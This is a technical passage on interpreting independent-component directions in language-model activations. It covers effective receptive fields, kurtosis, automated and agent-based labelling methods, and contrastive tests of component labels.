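| **Active on many tokens** | Turkish (Gemma, layer 24, C355): 1.2 | UK civic information (Gemma, layer 23, C567): 7.7 |

The Turkish component probably stays active for whole paragraphs of Turkish, but most Turkish words are recognisable on their own, so each new word can activate the component again without information from earlier ones. By contrast, few individual words would identify a passage as UK civic information. The header component should respond only briefly, but the model can recognise a header as repeated only if it has already processed the earlier one.

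This distinction matters for C67, the financial component in the trace of the bank sentence. If "cash" alone recovers C67, the word is enough to activate it. If recovering it requires the whole sentence back to "bank", the model is probably carrying information forward. Telling these cases apart would require an ERF for each token of the span, but Liu and Han's version averages over the highest-scoring tokens.

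### Differences between layers

In all three models, Liu and Han find that components with small ERFs dominate the early layers, though some components there need more context. The number of components with medium and large ERFs rises gradually in later layers, but many components there still respond to a single token. Components with the largest ERFs, including those that eleven tokens are not enough to recover, are often most common in the middle layers.

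The random sample of 50 Gemma components fits this description. All six components from layers 0 to 2 have an ERF of 1.0, but so does a component for the word "out" in layer 20 (the model's layers run from 0 to 25). The four components with the largest ERFs are in layers 6, 10, 13 and 18.

Three of those four respond to a repeated prefix, a repeated identifier whose number increases, and a reference back to one of two alternatives. All three patterns depend on comparing the current token with earlier text, so it makes sense that a short piece of text would not reproduce the responses. A high proportion of such components might explain the peak in the middle layers, but the sample is too small to test this.

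### ERF and kurtosis

Components with higher excess kurtosis tend to have smaller ERFs. Liu and Han measured this with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. The correlation was between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models, so the tendency is clear but has many exceptions.

Liu and Han use this to explain an earlier result of Cunningham and colleagues, who found that automatically written labels scored better for SAE features with higher kurtosis. According to Liu and Han, high-kurtosis directions are often active on particular words, surface forms or short phrases. The top examples then contain the cause of the response, which people and language models can easily describe. If the cause is further back in the text, a short excerpt may not contain it. They present this as a correlation and do not claim that relying on nearby text causes the better scores.

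Rarity could also explain the result, because high kurtosis largely indicates that a component is seldom active, regardless of how much context it needs. Rarity might improve automatic scores directly. A 30-token passage will often contain a past-tense verb but seldom the word "kick", so a scoring model given the label "past tense" may wrongly predict activity in many passages where the component is inactive. It will make few such errors with the label "kick".

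The audit contains a few components that can help separate the two explanations because they are rare but depend on context, or common but local. Among the components with high kurtosis and large ERFs, annotators had high confidence in the label "citation marker" in Gemma (kurtosis 94, ERF 7.5), but low confidence in the label for a memorised string in Qwen (kurtosis 184, ERF unrecovered). They found no reliable label for a Gemma component that responds to apostrophes (kurtosis 75, ERF unrecovered). Among the components with low kurtosis and an ERF of 1.0, they had high confidence in the labels "get" in Gemma (kurtosis 4.4) and "Water, Removed" in GPT-2 (kurtosis 6.7).

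These cases favour Liu and Han's explanation, but there are only a few of them, and they show human confidence, not automatic scores. A proper test would compare the automatic scores of components that are active on the same share of tokens but have different ERFs.

### ERF and unclear labels

Seven of the eight components that annotators could not label have an ERF above 4.5. Five of them have values of 4.6, 5.6, 7.4, 7.5 and 10.3, and the other two could not be recovered with eleven tokens. In Gemma and Qwen, by contrast, only 17 of the 83 components with high-confidence labels are above 4.5. This cut-off slightly exaggerates the difference, because one of the unlabelled components is only just above it.

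Annotators could still label most components with large ERFs. In Gemma and Qwen together, they reached high confidence for roughly 65% of the components with an ERF above 4.5 and about 90% of the rest.

Some of the difference has little to do with context. Five of the seven unclear components with large ERFs have an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, so they may be close to noise. A noise direction's score depends incidentally on the whole activation, so removing any of the text can change it unpredictably. Such a component would have a large ERF without responding to anything far back in the text.

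Among components with a kurtosis above 1.2, about 75% of those above the ERF cut-off have high-confidence labels, compared with about 95% of those below it. This gap is smaller than the one across all components. A high ERF therefore seems to be a useful warning that a component will be hard to label, provided the analyst also looks at kurtosis.

### Problems with the top-15 rule

Nothing in the method justifies 15 over another number. In the invented example, "deposit a check" recovers the component with a score of 5.2, compared with 14 for the full sentence. A rule that required half the full score would have rejected that phrase. A component can also regain its full score and still fail because 15 others are stronger at that token.

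The second kind of error probably explains the odd ERF of 1.7 in the audit for C59, one of Gemma's embedding components. A token's embedding doesn't depend on the preceding text, so adding text can't help to recover the component. Each example must either succeed at length 1 or fail at every length and receive the value 11. One failure among 14 examples would give (13 + 11)/14 ≈ 1.7, and one among 15 would also round to 1.7.

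This reconstruction is an inference, but it is the only possible outcome if the calculation follows the published definition. The likely cause is an example whose score is above half the component's maximum but not among the 15 largest at that token, so the component would fail even with the full text. The same could happen in any layer and would look like dependence on distant context.

Weak components are the most prone to this error. The unclear GPT-2 component in layer 2, with a kurtosis of −1.1, has a distribution almost as flat as a uniform one. A uniform distribution with a variance of 1 has no scores beyond 1.73, and the "after" component ranked only 21st when it scored 1.5. The layer 2 component might therefore often miss the top 15 even with its full context, which would explain why eleven tokens don't recover it. An analyst can check for this by applying the rule to the full text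 first and discarding examples that fail.

The rule is also stricter in layers with more components. Fifteen components are 0.65% of a layer with 2,304 but 2.6% of a layer with 576. In a layer with only 16, the minimum Liu and Han allow, almost any component would be in the top 15. Differences in ERF between layers may therefore partly reflect how many components each layer has. The newer fit in *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* has the same number of components in every layer, so its ERFs would be easier to compare across layers.

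### Stopping too early and giving up too soon

Using the shortest context that recovers a component can underestimate how much context it needs. Suppose a component ranks 14th when the model receives only "bank", 40th for "the bank" and "at the bank", and first for "stopped at the bank" and everything longer. If rank 14 counts as recovery and rank 40 does not, the value is 1, even though the component is recovered consistently only from four tokens onward. Defining the value as the shortest length from which the component is always recovered would give 4.

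Repeated attempts also make accidental success more likely. If the component's rank among 768 were random, it would be in the top 15 with the right sign about 1% of the time, so the chance of at least one success in eleven independent attempts would be about 10%. The attempts are not independent, since they all end with the same token, but a few of the short lengths for noisy components are probably accidents.

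The ceiling of eleven tokens, only about eight English words, causes the opposite error. A component that needs the previous sentence and one that needs the document's title can both be classed as unrecovered.

Averaging hides this further. The ERF of 7.7 for repeated headers could mean that every example needs about eight tokens, or that 59% of the examples are unrecovered and the others need three tokens on average. These suggest different labels, so it is better to report the share of unrecovered examples and the median length of the rest than a single mean.

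A small ERF also doesn't show that context is irrelevant. A component might activate on "bank" alone but not on "bank" after "grassy". The calculation uses only examples with high scores, so it can't detect preceding text that switches a component off. Detecting such text requires examples where the same word has a score near zero.

### Cutting text moves the target to the start

Removing text before the target changes the target's position as well as its context. In Liu and Han's tests, the target is never later than the eleventh token of the shortened text, or the twelfth if a start-of-text marker comes first. Components for an early position, like those at Maya's first "bank", could take up places in the top 15 for every shortened text, which would push out other components and raise the ERFs of those pushed out.

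The shift can also produce a misleadingly small ERF. A component in layer 7 of Qwen has the label "Post-title article start" and an ERF of 1.0. The label implies that a title comes first, but the one-token text contains no title. The component plausibly responds to being near the start of the text, and shortening the text puts any token there.

Language models tend to direct much of their attention to the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. *Why do LLMs Attend to First Token?* proposes that this prevents the representations of different tokens from becoming too similar. Activations at the first position can also be unusually large. Dividing each activation by its length removes the difference in size but not any difference in direction. So if the target token comes first, its activation may be quite unlike the one it has in the middle of a document.

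Gemma's tokenizer normally adds a start marker, which occupies this position. In the newer Gemma fit, the model processed each document with the marker, but the fitting sample excluded it. *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2* records no start marker. Liu and Han's definition of ERF doesn't mention one either, so anyone who reuses their values should check how the code treats the marker.

Some results suggest that a token's activation in the first position reflects more than its position. Gemma's component for "out" in layer 20 has an ERF of 1.0, which would be unlikely if a lone token's activation mostly reflected its position. But a strong response to one word may remain detectable when the effect of position hides a weaker response to a topic.

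An analyst can keep the position roughly constant by replacing the removed text with neutral text of the same length. The replacement's subject and wording may affect the result, so it helps to try several. If the component recovers with the same amount of original text each time, position probably isn't the cause. *Future projects* describes ERF as a heuristic and lists robustness tests and comparisons of recovery criteria as future work.

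### How much text to show and when to delete it

Despite these weaknesses, ERF helps an analyst decide how to examine a component. Liu and Han have annotators check it before reading the examples. If a component's ERF is small, the analyst often needs only the target and the words around it. Components with larger ERFs usually require longer excerpts or context ablation (deleting earlier text bit by bit and monitoring the score).

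As a rough rule, if the ERF is below 1.5 and every example is recovered, a few words before the target should be enough. Between 1.5 and 4.5, the excerpt should contain at least the longest stretch that any example needed, and preferably the whole sentence. Above 4.5, or if many examples are unrecovered, the analyst should start with the document from its beginning and delete text step by step. The limit of 4.5 comes from the small audit sample and may need adjusting for other fits.

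Halving the text at each step, always keeping the half that ends at the target, saves time with long documents. The table shows invented scores for two components.

| Tokens kept | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| 256 | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| 128 | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| 32 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| 16 | 0.9 | 2.9 |

Component A loses most of its score when the preceding text is cut from 128 to 64 tokens, so it probably depends on something specific in the 64 tokens removed, such as an earlier header. If a single token is responsible, six more halvings would locate it. Component B declines gradually, which is expected if many words contribute evidence about a topic. Plotting the score itself also avoids the top-15 rule.

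The analyst can then test the likely cause by putting only that piece back in front of the shortened text. If A's score returns to about 11 with the header but not with unrelated text of the same length, the label should mention the earlier header.

Deleting text from the front shows how much preceding text is enough, but not every word the component uses. In a passage about banking, removing "bank" may barely change the component's score at "cash" because "deposit" and "check" provide the same information. To find out whether "bank" contributes, the analyst has to remove the other financial words and compare the score at "cash" with and without "bank".

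## Labelling by language model or by matching annotations

Labelling by hand takes too long for a whole fit. A full-size fit of GPT-2 Small has 9,216 components across its 12 layers, and so 18,432 sides, whereas Liu and Han's annotators labelled one side each of 150 components. SAEs have even more features, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. If the data already come with annotations, such as the objects in an image, a program can instead check which annotation a component's top examples share.

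### From marked examples to a scored description

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard method in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2. A labelling model receives passages with the active tokens marked and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model, the scorer, uses the description to predict activity in other passages, and the accuracy of its predictions is the description's score.

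Paulo and colleagues' version uses passages of 32 tokens. They put delimiters around every run of active tokens and list the tokens' activation strengths after each passage. They instruct the model to write a concise description and not to list possible interpretations, which is awkward for a feature with two meanings. Labelling a million features with Llama 3.1 70B would cost about $200. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) survey the many variants of this approach in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*.

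There are three main ways to score a description. In simulation, the original method, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature responds at every token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. In detection, the scorer judges only whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, a few of them wrongly on purpose, and the scorer judges whether every marked token fits the description.

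These tests differ in how well they distinguish a label for one word from a label for a longer stretch of text. Suppose one component responds only to the word "bank" and another to all financial words. If an analyst swaps their labels, the first component's label is too broad and the second's is too narrow.

| Test | "Financial words" for the "bank" component | "The word 'bank'" for the financial component |
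|---|---|---|
| Detection | Finds the error only if some passages have the word without the subject, or the reverse | The same |
| Fuzzing | Usually misses the error, because "bank" is a financial word | Finds the error, because marks on "deposit" and "cash" don't fit |
| Simulation | Finds the error (correlation 0.40) | Finds the error (correlation 0.40) |

The correlations are for a 20-token passage with five financial words, one of them "bank", and scores that are either high or zero. Only simulation reliably finds both errors. Fuzzing could also find the first error if the wrong marks came from the same passage, such as a mark on "cash" where only "bank" is active.

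Two of Paulo and colleagues' SAE features illustrate the difference. One label described web addresses containing query parameters. It scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could recognise a web address but not predict which part of it would activate the feature. The other label described verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because it described the right kind of token but was too vague about the contexts in which those tokens activate the feature.

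Paulo and colleagues recommend detection and fuzzing partly because they cost less. With 100 passages per feature and Llama as the scorer, they estimate that 100,000 features would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. Cost matters less for ICA because it has far fewer directions. Simulating all 18,432 sides in GPT-2 Small would cost about $660 at that price, so an analyst who needs to distinguish words from passages can afford simulation.

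### The 2023 comparison that made ICA look weak

Cunningham and colleagues used simulation to compare SAE features with ICA components and other directions in Pythia-70M, a six-layer model with 512 coordinates. They scored 150 features per method. GPT-4 wrote each label from five 64-token fragments with high activations. GPT-3.5 then simulated the feature on five other fragments with high activations and five random ones.

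ICA scored highest among the alternatives to SAEs. The SAE features scored much higher than the ICA components in the early layers, about the same in layer 4, and barely higher in the final layer. Scores also varied widely between SAE features. Among the first five features in layer 1, a label about the letter W scored 0.55, one about legal terms scored 0.19, and one about actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11.

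Lack of data is unlikely to explain this result. ICA had less data than the SAEs, but it still had about 4 million residual-stream activations, four times as many as Liu and Han used per layer, in a model with fewer coordinates than any of theirs. Poor convergence is a more plausible explanation, since few of Liu and Han's fits to unmodified GPT-2 activations converged, though Cunningham and colleagues don't report whether theirs did.

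The treatment of sign may have mattered more. Cunningham and colleagues chose the fragments with the highest activations, which normally means the most positive ones when scores are signed. This would have labelled Liu and Han's "after" component from the wrong fragments, because its large scores are negative. If that happened to half of the components, it could have lowered ICA's average considerably. Cunningham and colleagues report replacing negative values with zeros for random directions and single coordinates, but don't say what they did for ICA.

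They did test another possible source of unfairness, that an SAE feature is inactive on most tokens while an ICA component always has some score. They repeated the comparison with only a fixed number of ICA or PCA directions active at each token, matching the average for an SAE. The difference in sparsity accounted for at most a small part of the SAEs' advantage.

The comparison is also dated because older language models wrote and scored the labels. Those models sometimes struggled with patterns centred on the previous or next token, which would have favoured features that respond to a single word. Liu and Han improved the fitting of ICA but did not repeat the comparison of automatic labels, instead comparing ICA with SAEs through probing, interventions, and the overlap between their directions and activity. A rerun would need converged fits, a separate label for each side of a component,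 and thresholds that leave equal shares of tokens active.

### Agents that test their own labels

The standard pipeline writes a label once and then scores it. More recent systems revise the label using test results, much as Liu and Han's annotators revise theirs by testing them on sentences they write themselves.

In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) give GPT-5 ten top examples of an SAE feature and have it propose four explanations. For each explanation, GPT-5 writes a text that should activate the feature. The system runs the text through the model under study, measures the feature's activation, and accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries another text. It can accept several explanations for the same feature.

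For one feature in Qwen3-4B, the existing label was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The feature didn't respond to "won't" or "don't" in the tests, so the system narrowed the label to the ending of "can't". Examples with near-zero activation, such as "won't", would have exposed this error, but the standard pipeline doesn't search for them. For another feature, in Gemma 2 2B, the existing label was about locks and synchronization in computer code. The tests supported this label and also showed that the feature doesn't respond to a lock on a door.

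Han and colleagues compared SAGE's labels with those on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE features, using ten features from each of four layers in each of three models. Generative accuracy measures how reliably new text written from a label activates the feature. Averaged over the 12 layers, it was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia. Predictive accuracy, which measures how well a label predicts activations on other text, differed less, at 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia. Generative accuracy is the measure closest to what SAGE does when it revises labels, so the gain in predictive accuracy is probably a better guide to how much the labels improved.

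In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) describe a system that tests each hypothesis about a feature by writing 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar controls that should not. It ranks the hypotheses on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the difference in activation between the two groups, and revises them to fix the weakest results. One feature's label was first about knowledge and understanding in technical troubleshooting, but after revision it correctly mentioned that the text was in informal French. When different hypotheses do about equally well, the system reports that the feature has several meanings.

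The main result is weak evidence that revising hypotheses improves them. A revised hypothesis ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But each feature had one original hypothesis and up to four revised ones. If all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time by chance. Showing that revision helps would require comparing the original with a single final hypothesis on new texts.

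*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also uses several agents, which explain neurons that respond to more than one concept. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), agents write descriptions of neurons and test the descriptions by detection, simulation and writing new inputs.

These agents need only a way to measure a direction's activation on any text. An ICA component's score is such a measure, so the methods could work on components with little change. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando have already run their method on ordinary neurons as well as SAE features.

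### Explainers that read the direction itself

Another approach is to train a language model to describe a direction without reading any examples. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a prompt containing a placeholder token. After the model's second layer, the system scales the direction to the same length as the activation at that token and adds it to that activation. The model then writes a description.

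The training begins with existing labels from Neuronpedia. The explainer then writes several descriptions of each new SAE feature, and another language model writes texts that match each description. The system measures how strongly the feature responds to these texts and pairs a description that produced a strong response with one that produced a weaker one. Training on these pairs makes the explainer more likely to write descriptions that produce strong responses. He and colleagues do this twice, using the improved explainer to produce the second set of pairs.

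They tested two layers in each of three models and compared the results with Neuronpedia labels written by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The trained explainer had the highest generative accuracy in all six layers. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, it scored 46% and 55% in the two layers, against 40% and 49% for the best Neuronpedia labels. In the second of these layers, however, the Neuronpedia labels were slightly more accurate for identifying which inputs activate a feature, at 86% against 84%.

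The reward for a label is the highest activation that any text based on it produces, so a label could score well by describing only the strongest examples. For one Gemma feature, a label listed the programming language Dart, one of its libraries and several programming terms. A text based on this label produced an activation of 136, well above the feature's listed maximum of 81. This is good evidence that the feature responds strongly to such code, but its weaker activations could have a broader cause.

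An ICA component could go into the placeholder in the same way. The explainer is trained on the directions that SAE features write, so the equivalent would be a column of ICA's writing map, $D$. But each explainer was trained on features from one model's SAEs, and ICA directions may differ enough from those that it labels them poorly. It would be safer to train it on ICA components, with their scores in place of SAE activations.

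### Generating text that activates a direction

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, train a model to write examples instead of descriptions. They call it a maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM). It receives a direction $v$ and writes a text $x$, which an unmodified copy of the original model then processes. The reward is the highest cosine similarity between the direction and the activation $h_t(x)$ at any token:

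$$s(v,x)=\max_t\cos\big(v,h_t(x)\big).$$

The reward doesn't depend on labels or on another model's evaluation, and anyone can check an example by running the original model on it. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained one MAEM, for layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B, on activations from English text and on the directions of a sparse autoencoder.

The MAEM wrote eight texts for each SAE feature it had not trained on, and for 89% of these features, at least one text activated the feature. For 30% of the features, the best text produced a higher activation than any in the corpus. The MAEM also worked on steering vectors, which change a model's output when added to its activations, although it had not trained on any. A language model picked the right concept out of ten for 95.8% of these vectors when given eight of the MAEM's texts, and for 61.4% when given eight examples from a search through 10 million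 tokens.

This method suits ICA particularly well because Liu and Han's fits divide each activation by its length. If $r_j$ is the row of the reading map for component $j$, its score on an activation $x$ is

$$s_j=r_j\cdot\frac{x}{\|x\|}-r_j\cdot\mu=\|r_j\|\cos(r_j,x)-r_j\cdot\mu.$$

Only the cosine depends on the text, so an example that maximises the MAEM's reward for $r_j$ also maximises the component's score. The negative side would use $-r_j$. *Future projects* points to a tutorial for fitting ICA to one layer of Qwen3.6-27B, and the MAEM could be combined with that ICA fit if the fit uses layer 42.

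Labelling with the MAEM may not work equally well for every component. Whitening gives extra weight to directions in which the activations vary little, so even a high ICA score may correspond to a fairly small cosine. The MAEM may have had little training on such directions. In another test, De Schamphelaere and colleagues used small modifications to a model, each of which detects a trigger along a single reading direction. 69% of the generated texts named the right trigger when it was a word such as "Norway" or "violin", but none did when it was a three-digit code.

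The 69% is for the better sign of each direction. Including the texts for both signs lowers the figure to 35%, almost exactly half, so the texts for the other sign contained very little information about the trigger.

The generated examples also can't replace the usual top examples. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave them to a labelling model, it described SAE features less well than it did from corpus text, probably in part because the generated texts are less varied. Generated examples are more useful for checking whether a label also covers text that the corpus lacks.

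### Matching components to existing annotations

If someone has already annotated the data, a program can label components without a language model. Kitano and colleagues did this for image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 3 4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used ten photographs for each of 74 object categories from COCO, a public collection in which people have outlined the objects. Each image token represents a patch of the photograph, and they gave it the category whose outlined objects overlap the patch most, or "background" if none overlap it.

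For each component, they took the 100 tokens with the highest scores. If most of these tokens had the same object category, they counted the component as selective for that object. If the standard deviation of the tokens' coordinates was smaller than one patch, they counted it as selective for position. Tokens spread evenly over a three-by-three block of patches would meet this criterion, with a standard deviation of 0.82 patches, but tokens spread evenly over a four-by-four block would not, with 1.12.

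In all three models, object components were common in the shallow layers and rarer in the middle ones. Their number rose again in the deeper layers of Gemma and LLaVA but stayed low in Qwen. Position components increased markedly in Qwen's deeper layers, while the other two models had fewer and showed little change. Kitano and colleagues point out that when object components become rarer, the model may still have the information, spread over several directions.

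Under the object rule, all of the top 100 tokens could come from a single photograph, since an image has 256 or more tokens on average. A component that responds to one particular picture of a zebra would then count as a zebra component. Counting photographs instead of tokens would prevent this. The position rule is less vulnerable because an image has only one token at each position, so 100 tokens that close together must come from several images. But the rule is strict, and a component for the whole left edge or the upper half of the image would probably fail it.

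The same method could work on text, with annotations such as parts of speech, languages, topics or the Pile's source label for each document. A majority rule would be too simple, because several annotations may fit the same component. The table gives invented numbers for a component that is active on 1,000 tokens.

| Annotation | Tokens with the annotation | Of these, active | Share of active tokens covered | Share of annotated tokens active |
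|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 200,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 0.5% |
| The word "bank" | 1,100 | 950 | 95% | 86% |
| Financial article | 60,000 | 800 | 80% | 1.3% |

All three annotations pass the majority rule, but only "bank" also has a high value in the last column. A component that stayed active throughout financial articles would have a high value there for "financial article". Comparing annotations of different lengths can help distinguish a response to a word from one that spans a passage. However, this method can only find properties that someone has thought to annotate.

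### Adapting the pipeline to ICA

A language model can label ICA components with the standard pipeline, but the prompts and scores need changes. Each side of a component needs its own prompt and its own list of top examples. Examples from the opposite side can be useful as a contrast if they are marked as such in the prompt.

ICA scores also lack a natural zero. Paulo and colleagues justify yes-or-no tests by pointing out that an SAE feature is inactive on most tokens. For ICA, the analyst has to choose a threshold. With a threshold of 5, for example, detection could use passages where the score exceeds 5 and passages where it never exceeds 2, leaving out the unclear cases.

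Simulation doesn't need a threshold, but background variation limits the possible score. Suppose a component with a total variance of 1 averages 8 points higher on 1% of tokens than on the rest. The difference between the two groups accounts for $0.01\times0.99\times8^2\approx0.63$ of the variance, so a label that identified the active tokens perfectly would reach a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.63}\approx0.80$ on random text. If the difference were 4 points, the limit would be 0.40. Simulation scores for ICA and SAEs are therefore hard to compare without accounting for this limit.

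The length of the passages should depend on the component's ERF. Paulo and colleagues used 32 tokens and expected to describe features that are active over longer contexts less well, so they left those for future work. Thirty-two tokens are ample for a component with an ERF of 1. If eleven tokens aren't enough to recover a component's score, the prompt should include enough earlier text to recover it, which may be hundreds of tokens.

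The prompt should also include the score for every token, because marking only the active tokens hides how the score changes between them. Cunningham and colleagues gave GPT-4 a number from 0 to 10 for each token. For ICA, the range could be −10 to 10. The scores would then show whether a financial component stays active on "waiting in line" or drops until "deposit". The prompt needs text after the peak to show how long the component stays active, but it should also state that later text can't have influenced earlier scores.

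Liu and Han left automatic labelling for later. *Future projects* suggests using the top examples, opposite-side examples, signed scores, ERF, traces and prompt tests to propose labels, which people would then verify. Cunningham and colleagues already used GPT-4 to label ICA components in 2023, and Kitano and colleagues automatically classified ICA components for images, but neither group used all these kinds of evidence.

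On 9 November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced ICA Lens together with 1.3 million community explanations. The headline also includes 8.6 million neurons and doesn't link the explanations to ICA components. The 150 components from Liu and Han's audit would be a good first test for an automatic labeller, because people have already labelled most of them and recorded where they were unsure.

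## Testing a label on new text

Annotators and language models write labels to fit the examples they see, so a good fit to those examples is weak evidence that a label is correct. A better test is whether the label predicts the component's scores on text that wasn't used to write it. An analyst can write new sentences that distinguish between possible labels or take random passages from unused documents, and each method catches errors that the other misses.

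### Contrastive prompts

To test each label, Liu and Han write sentences that should activate the component and matched controls that should not. Each control should differ from its partner only in the property that the label names. The analyst decides in advance which token to read and which sign to expect, runs the sentences through the model, and records the component's score at that token and its rank among all components there. *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, the ICA Lens project page, requires the annotator to revise the label if the scores are weak or the ranks are low where the label predicts activity.

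The table shows the published tests for two GPT-2 components, C192 in layer 0 and C368 in layer 10.

| Label | Test sentence | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| After | "I went outside to play after I finished my homework" | −22.4 | 1 |
| After | "The puppy ran after the ball" | −22.7 | 1 |
| After | The first sentence with "when" | −1.0 | 18 |
| After | The second sentence with "through" | +1.5 | 21 |
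| Gaming language | Advice not to fight before "dragon" unless the jungler has "Smite" | +21.5 | 1 |
| Gaming language | "the healers get overwhelmed by the damage" | +16.4 | 1 |
| Gaming language | Advice not to leave before dinner unless everyone has arrived | +0.2 | 634 |
| Gaming language | "the team gets overwhelmed by the workload" | −0.3 | 471 |

The sentences for "after" are well chosen. The word introduces an earlier event in the first and describes a chase in the second, yet the scores are almost the same. Replacing "after" with "when" keeps a relation in time, but the response nearly disappears. The component therefore responds to the word and not to the idea of one event following another.

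The controls for "gaming language" keep the grammar and change the topic. The target in the sentence about healers is "by", which has nothing to do with games, so the high score must come from the preceding text. This is good evidence for a label that covers more than single words. But the controls are about dinner and office work, so they don't rule out that the component responds to combat in general. A sentence about army medics who "get overwhelmed by the casualties" would be a closer control, and one about a football team would test whether the component responds to competitive team play.

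Liu and Han had only medium confidence in the label "repetition of a prior section header" for C738 in layer 8. C738 scored −11.2 and ranked first at the "2" in a text with the headings "Section 1: Discovery" and "Section 2: Analysis". It also scored −7.5 and ranked second when the entry "Cat" was repeated in a made-up list of animals and their noises. That list has no section headers, so the label is probably too narrow. "Repeated item in a structured list" would cover both cases.

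The targets also differ. "Cat" is itself the repeated word, while "2" is new and follows a repeated word. Two useful controls would be the second heading alone and the same pair with the first heading changed to "Chapter 1", which both test whether the component depends on the earlier match. An ordinary story in which a cat appears twice would test whether it depends on the list format.

Two activating sentences per label are very few. A label that succeeded on only 22% of the sentences an analyst might write for it would still pass two tests in a row about 5% of the time. Ten successes out of ten would rule out success rates below about 74% at the same level of confidence, and thirty out of thirty would rule out those below 90%. Liu and Han also revise a label until it agrees with their tests, so the revised label has to be tested on new sentences rather than the ones that led to the revision.

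### A punctuation mark labelled as a theme

A label can describe the wrong thing even when every prompt gives the expected result. Liu and Han labelled C17 in layer 7 of GPT-2 "scientific research, citation", with high confidence, and classed it as a sentence component. All four published tests seemed to support them.

| Text | Expected | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Smith, J., & Lee, K. (2021)." | Active | −9.5 | 1 |
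| A reference to *Attention is all you need*, with author, year and title | Active | −16.0 | 1 |
| A sentence calling "Smith and Lee (2021)" a fictional patent citation | Inactive | −2.1 | 14 |
| A sentence about Ashish Vaswani's team publishing *Attention Is All You Need* in 2017 | Inactive | +0.1 | 639 |

A second expert later tested the label again and changed it to "scientific reference-title final period". On this account, the component responds to the period at the end of a title in a scientific reference, and the research, authors and title matter only as context for identifying that period.

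The published controls already counted against the "scientific research" half of the original label. The sentence about Vaswani's team is about scientific research and names the same author, year and paper as the reference that scored −16.0, yet its score is practically zero. Liu and Han treated it as a sentence that should not activate the component because it isn't a formal citation, which was consistent with "citation" but not with "scientific research".

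The test did not rule out the "citation" half of the label because the subject, format and punctuation all changed together. Both activating texts were entries from a reference list, and both controls were ordinary sentences. If the top examples were also the ends of references, they would all have shared the same three features, and reading more of them would not have helped separate those features.

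The simplest control uses the original passage. The reference to *Attention is all you need* has several tokens between the year and the final period, and by then the model has processed enough text to recognise a reference. A component for citations should therefore be active on the words of the title as well as on the final period, while a component for the final period should be close to zero until the end. The table gives two more controls that distinguish the labels.

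| Text | Token to read | Prediction of "scientific research, citation" | Prediction of "final period of a reference title" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same reference, unchanged | "all" in the title | High | Near zero |
| The same reference, ending in a semicolon | The semicolon | High | Near zero |
| A paragraph about an experiment, without references | The last period | High | Near zero |

The ERF also gave reason to doubt that C17 responds to text about research. C17 has an ERF of 2.0, so on average two tokens were enough to bring back its response. Two tokens can seldom establish that a text is about research, but they can show that a bracket has closed before a period.

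The revised label may not be quite right either. The text "Smith, J., & Lee, K. (2021)." contains no title, but C17 still ranked first with a score of −9.5. Perhaps C17 responds to several periods within a reference and most strongly to the one after the title. Testing a reference to a cookbook in the same format would show whether "scientific" belongs in the label.

### Controls for labels that span a passage

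C17 was mislabelled because several properties of the text always occurred together. For any label that names a topic, a construction or a type of document, the analyst should therefore separate the likely trigger word from the surrounding text. Five changes to the text achieve most of this separation. The next table applies them to a component that peaks at "bank" in a passage about money, and gives the result expected under each of three labels.

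| Change | "The word 'bank'" | "Financial words" | "Financial passage" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move "bank" to a later place | The peak moves with it | Only that peak moves | The score is high before "bank" |
| Keep the topic, remove "bank" | No response | Peaks at "deposit" and "cash" | High throughout |
| Keep "bank", change the topic to a river | Peak at "bank" | Peak at "bank" | Near zero |
| Shuffle the sentences | The peak follows "bank" | The peaks follow the words | High once finance has come up |
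| Read ordinary words such as "the" at several positions | Near zero | Near zero | High |

Removing the word would be enough to distinguish these three labels, as long as the analyst reads the whole trace. The other changes guard against explanations that nobody has thought of yet. Moving the word can show that the component depends on the word's position in the sentence. Changing the topic can show that the component depends on both the word and the topic, in which case neither "bank" nor "finance" is an adequate label.

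The new topic has to come before the target, as in "From the canoe she could see the muddy bank".

Shuffling the sentences of a passage keeps the vocabulary and most of the topic but changes their order. A component labelled "finance" should still be active after the first financial sentence, wherever that sentence now appears. A component labelled "repeated heading" should respond to whichever heading now comes second. A component labelled "conclusion of an argument" should weaken, since the concluding sentence may now come before the reasons. A single shuffle can put an unusual sentence just before the target, so averaging over several shuffles is better.

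Some components respond to the start of a document, so an analyst should also test whether position affects the score. The analyst can put the same passage after 20, 200 and 800 tokens of neutral text, which stays within the 1,024 tokens per document that Liu and Han used. If the score falls steadily as the passage moves later in the document, the label should mention position.

A good label for a component like C17 therefore names both the tokens that score high and the context they must appear in, as in "minus sign in an algebraic expression". If the label were only "algebra", a reader would have to guess whether the numbers and letters also activate the component.

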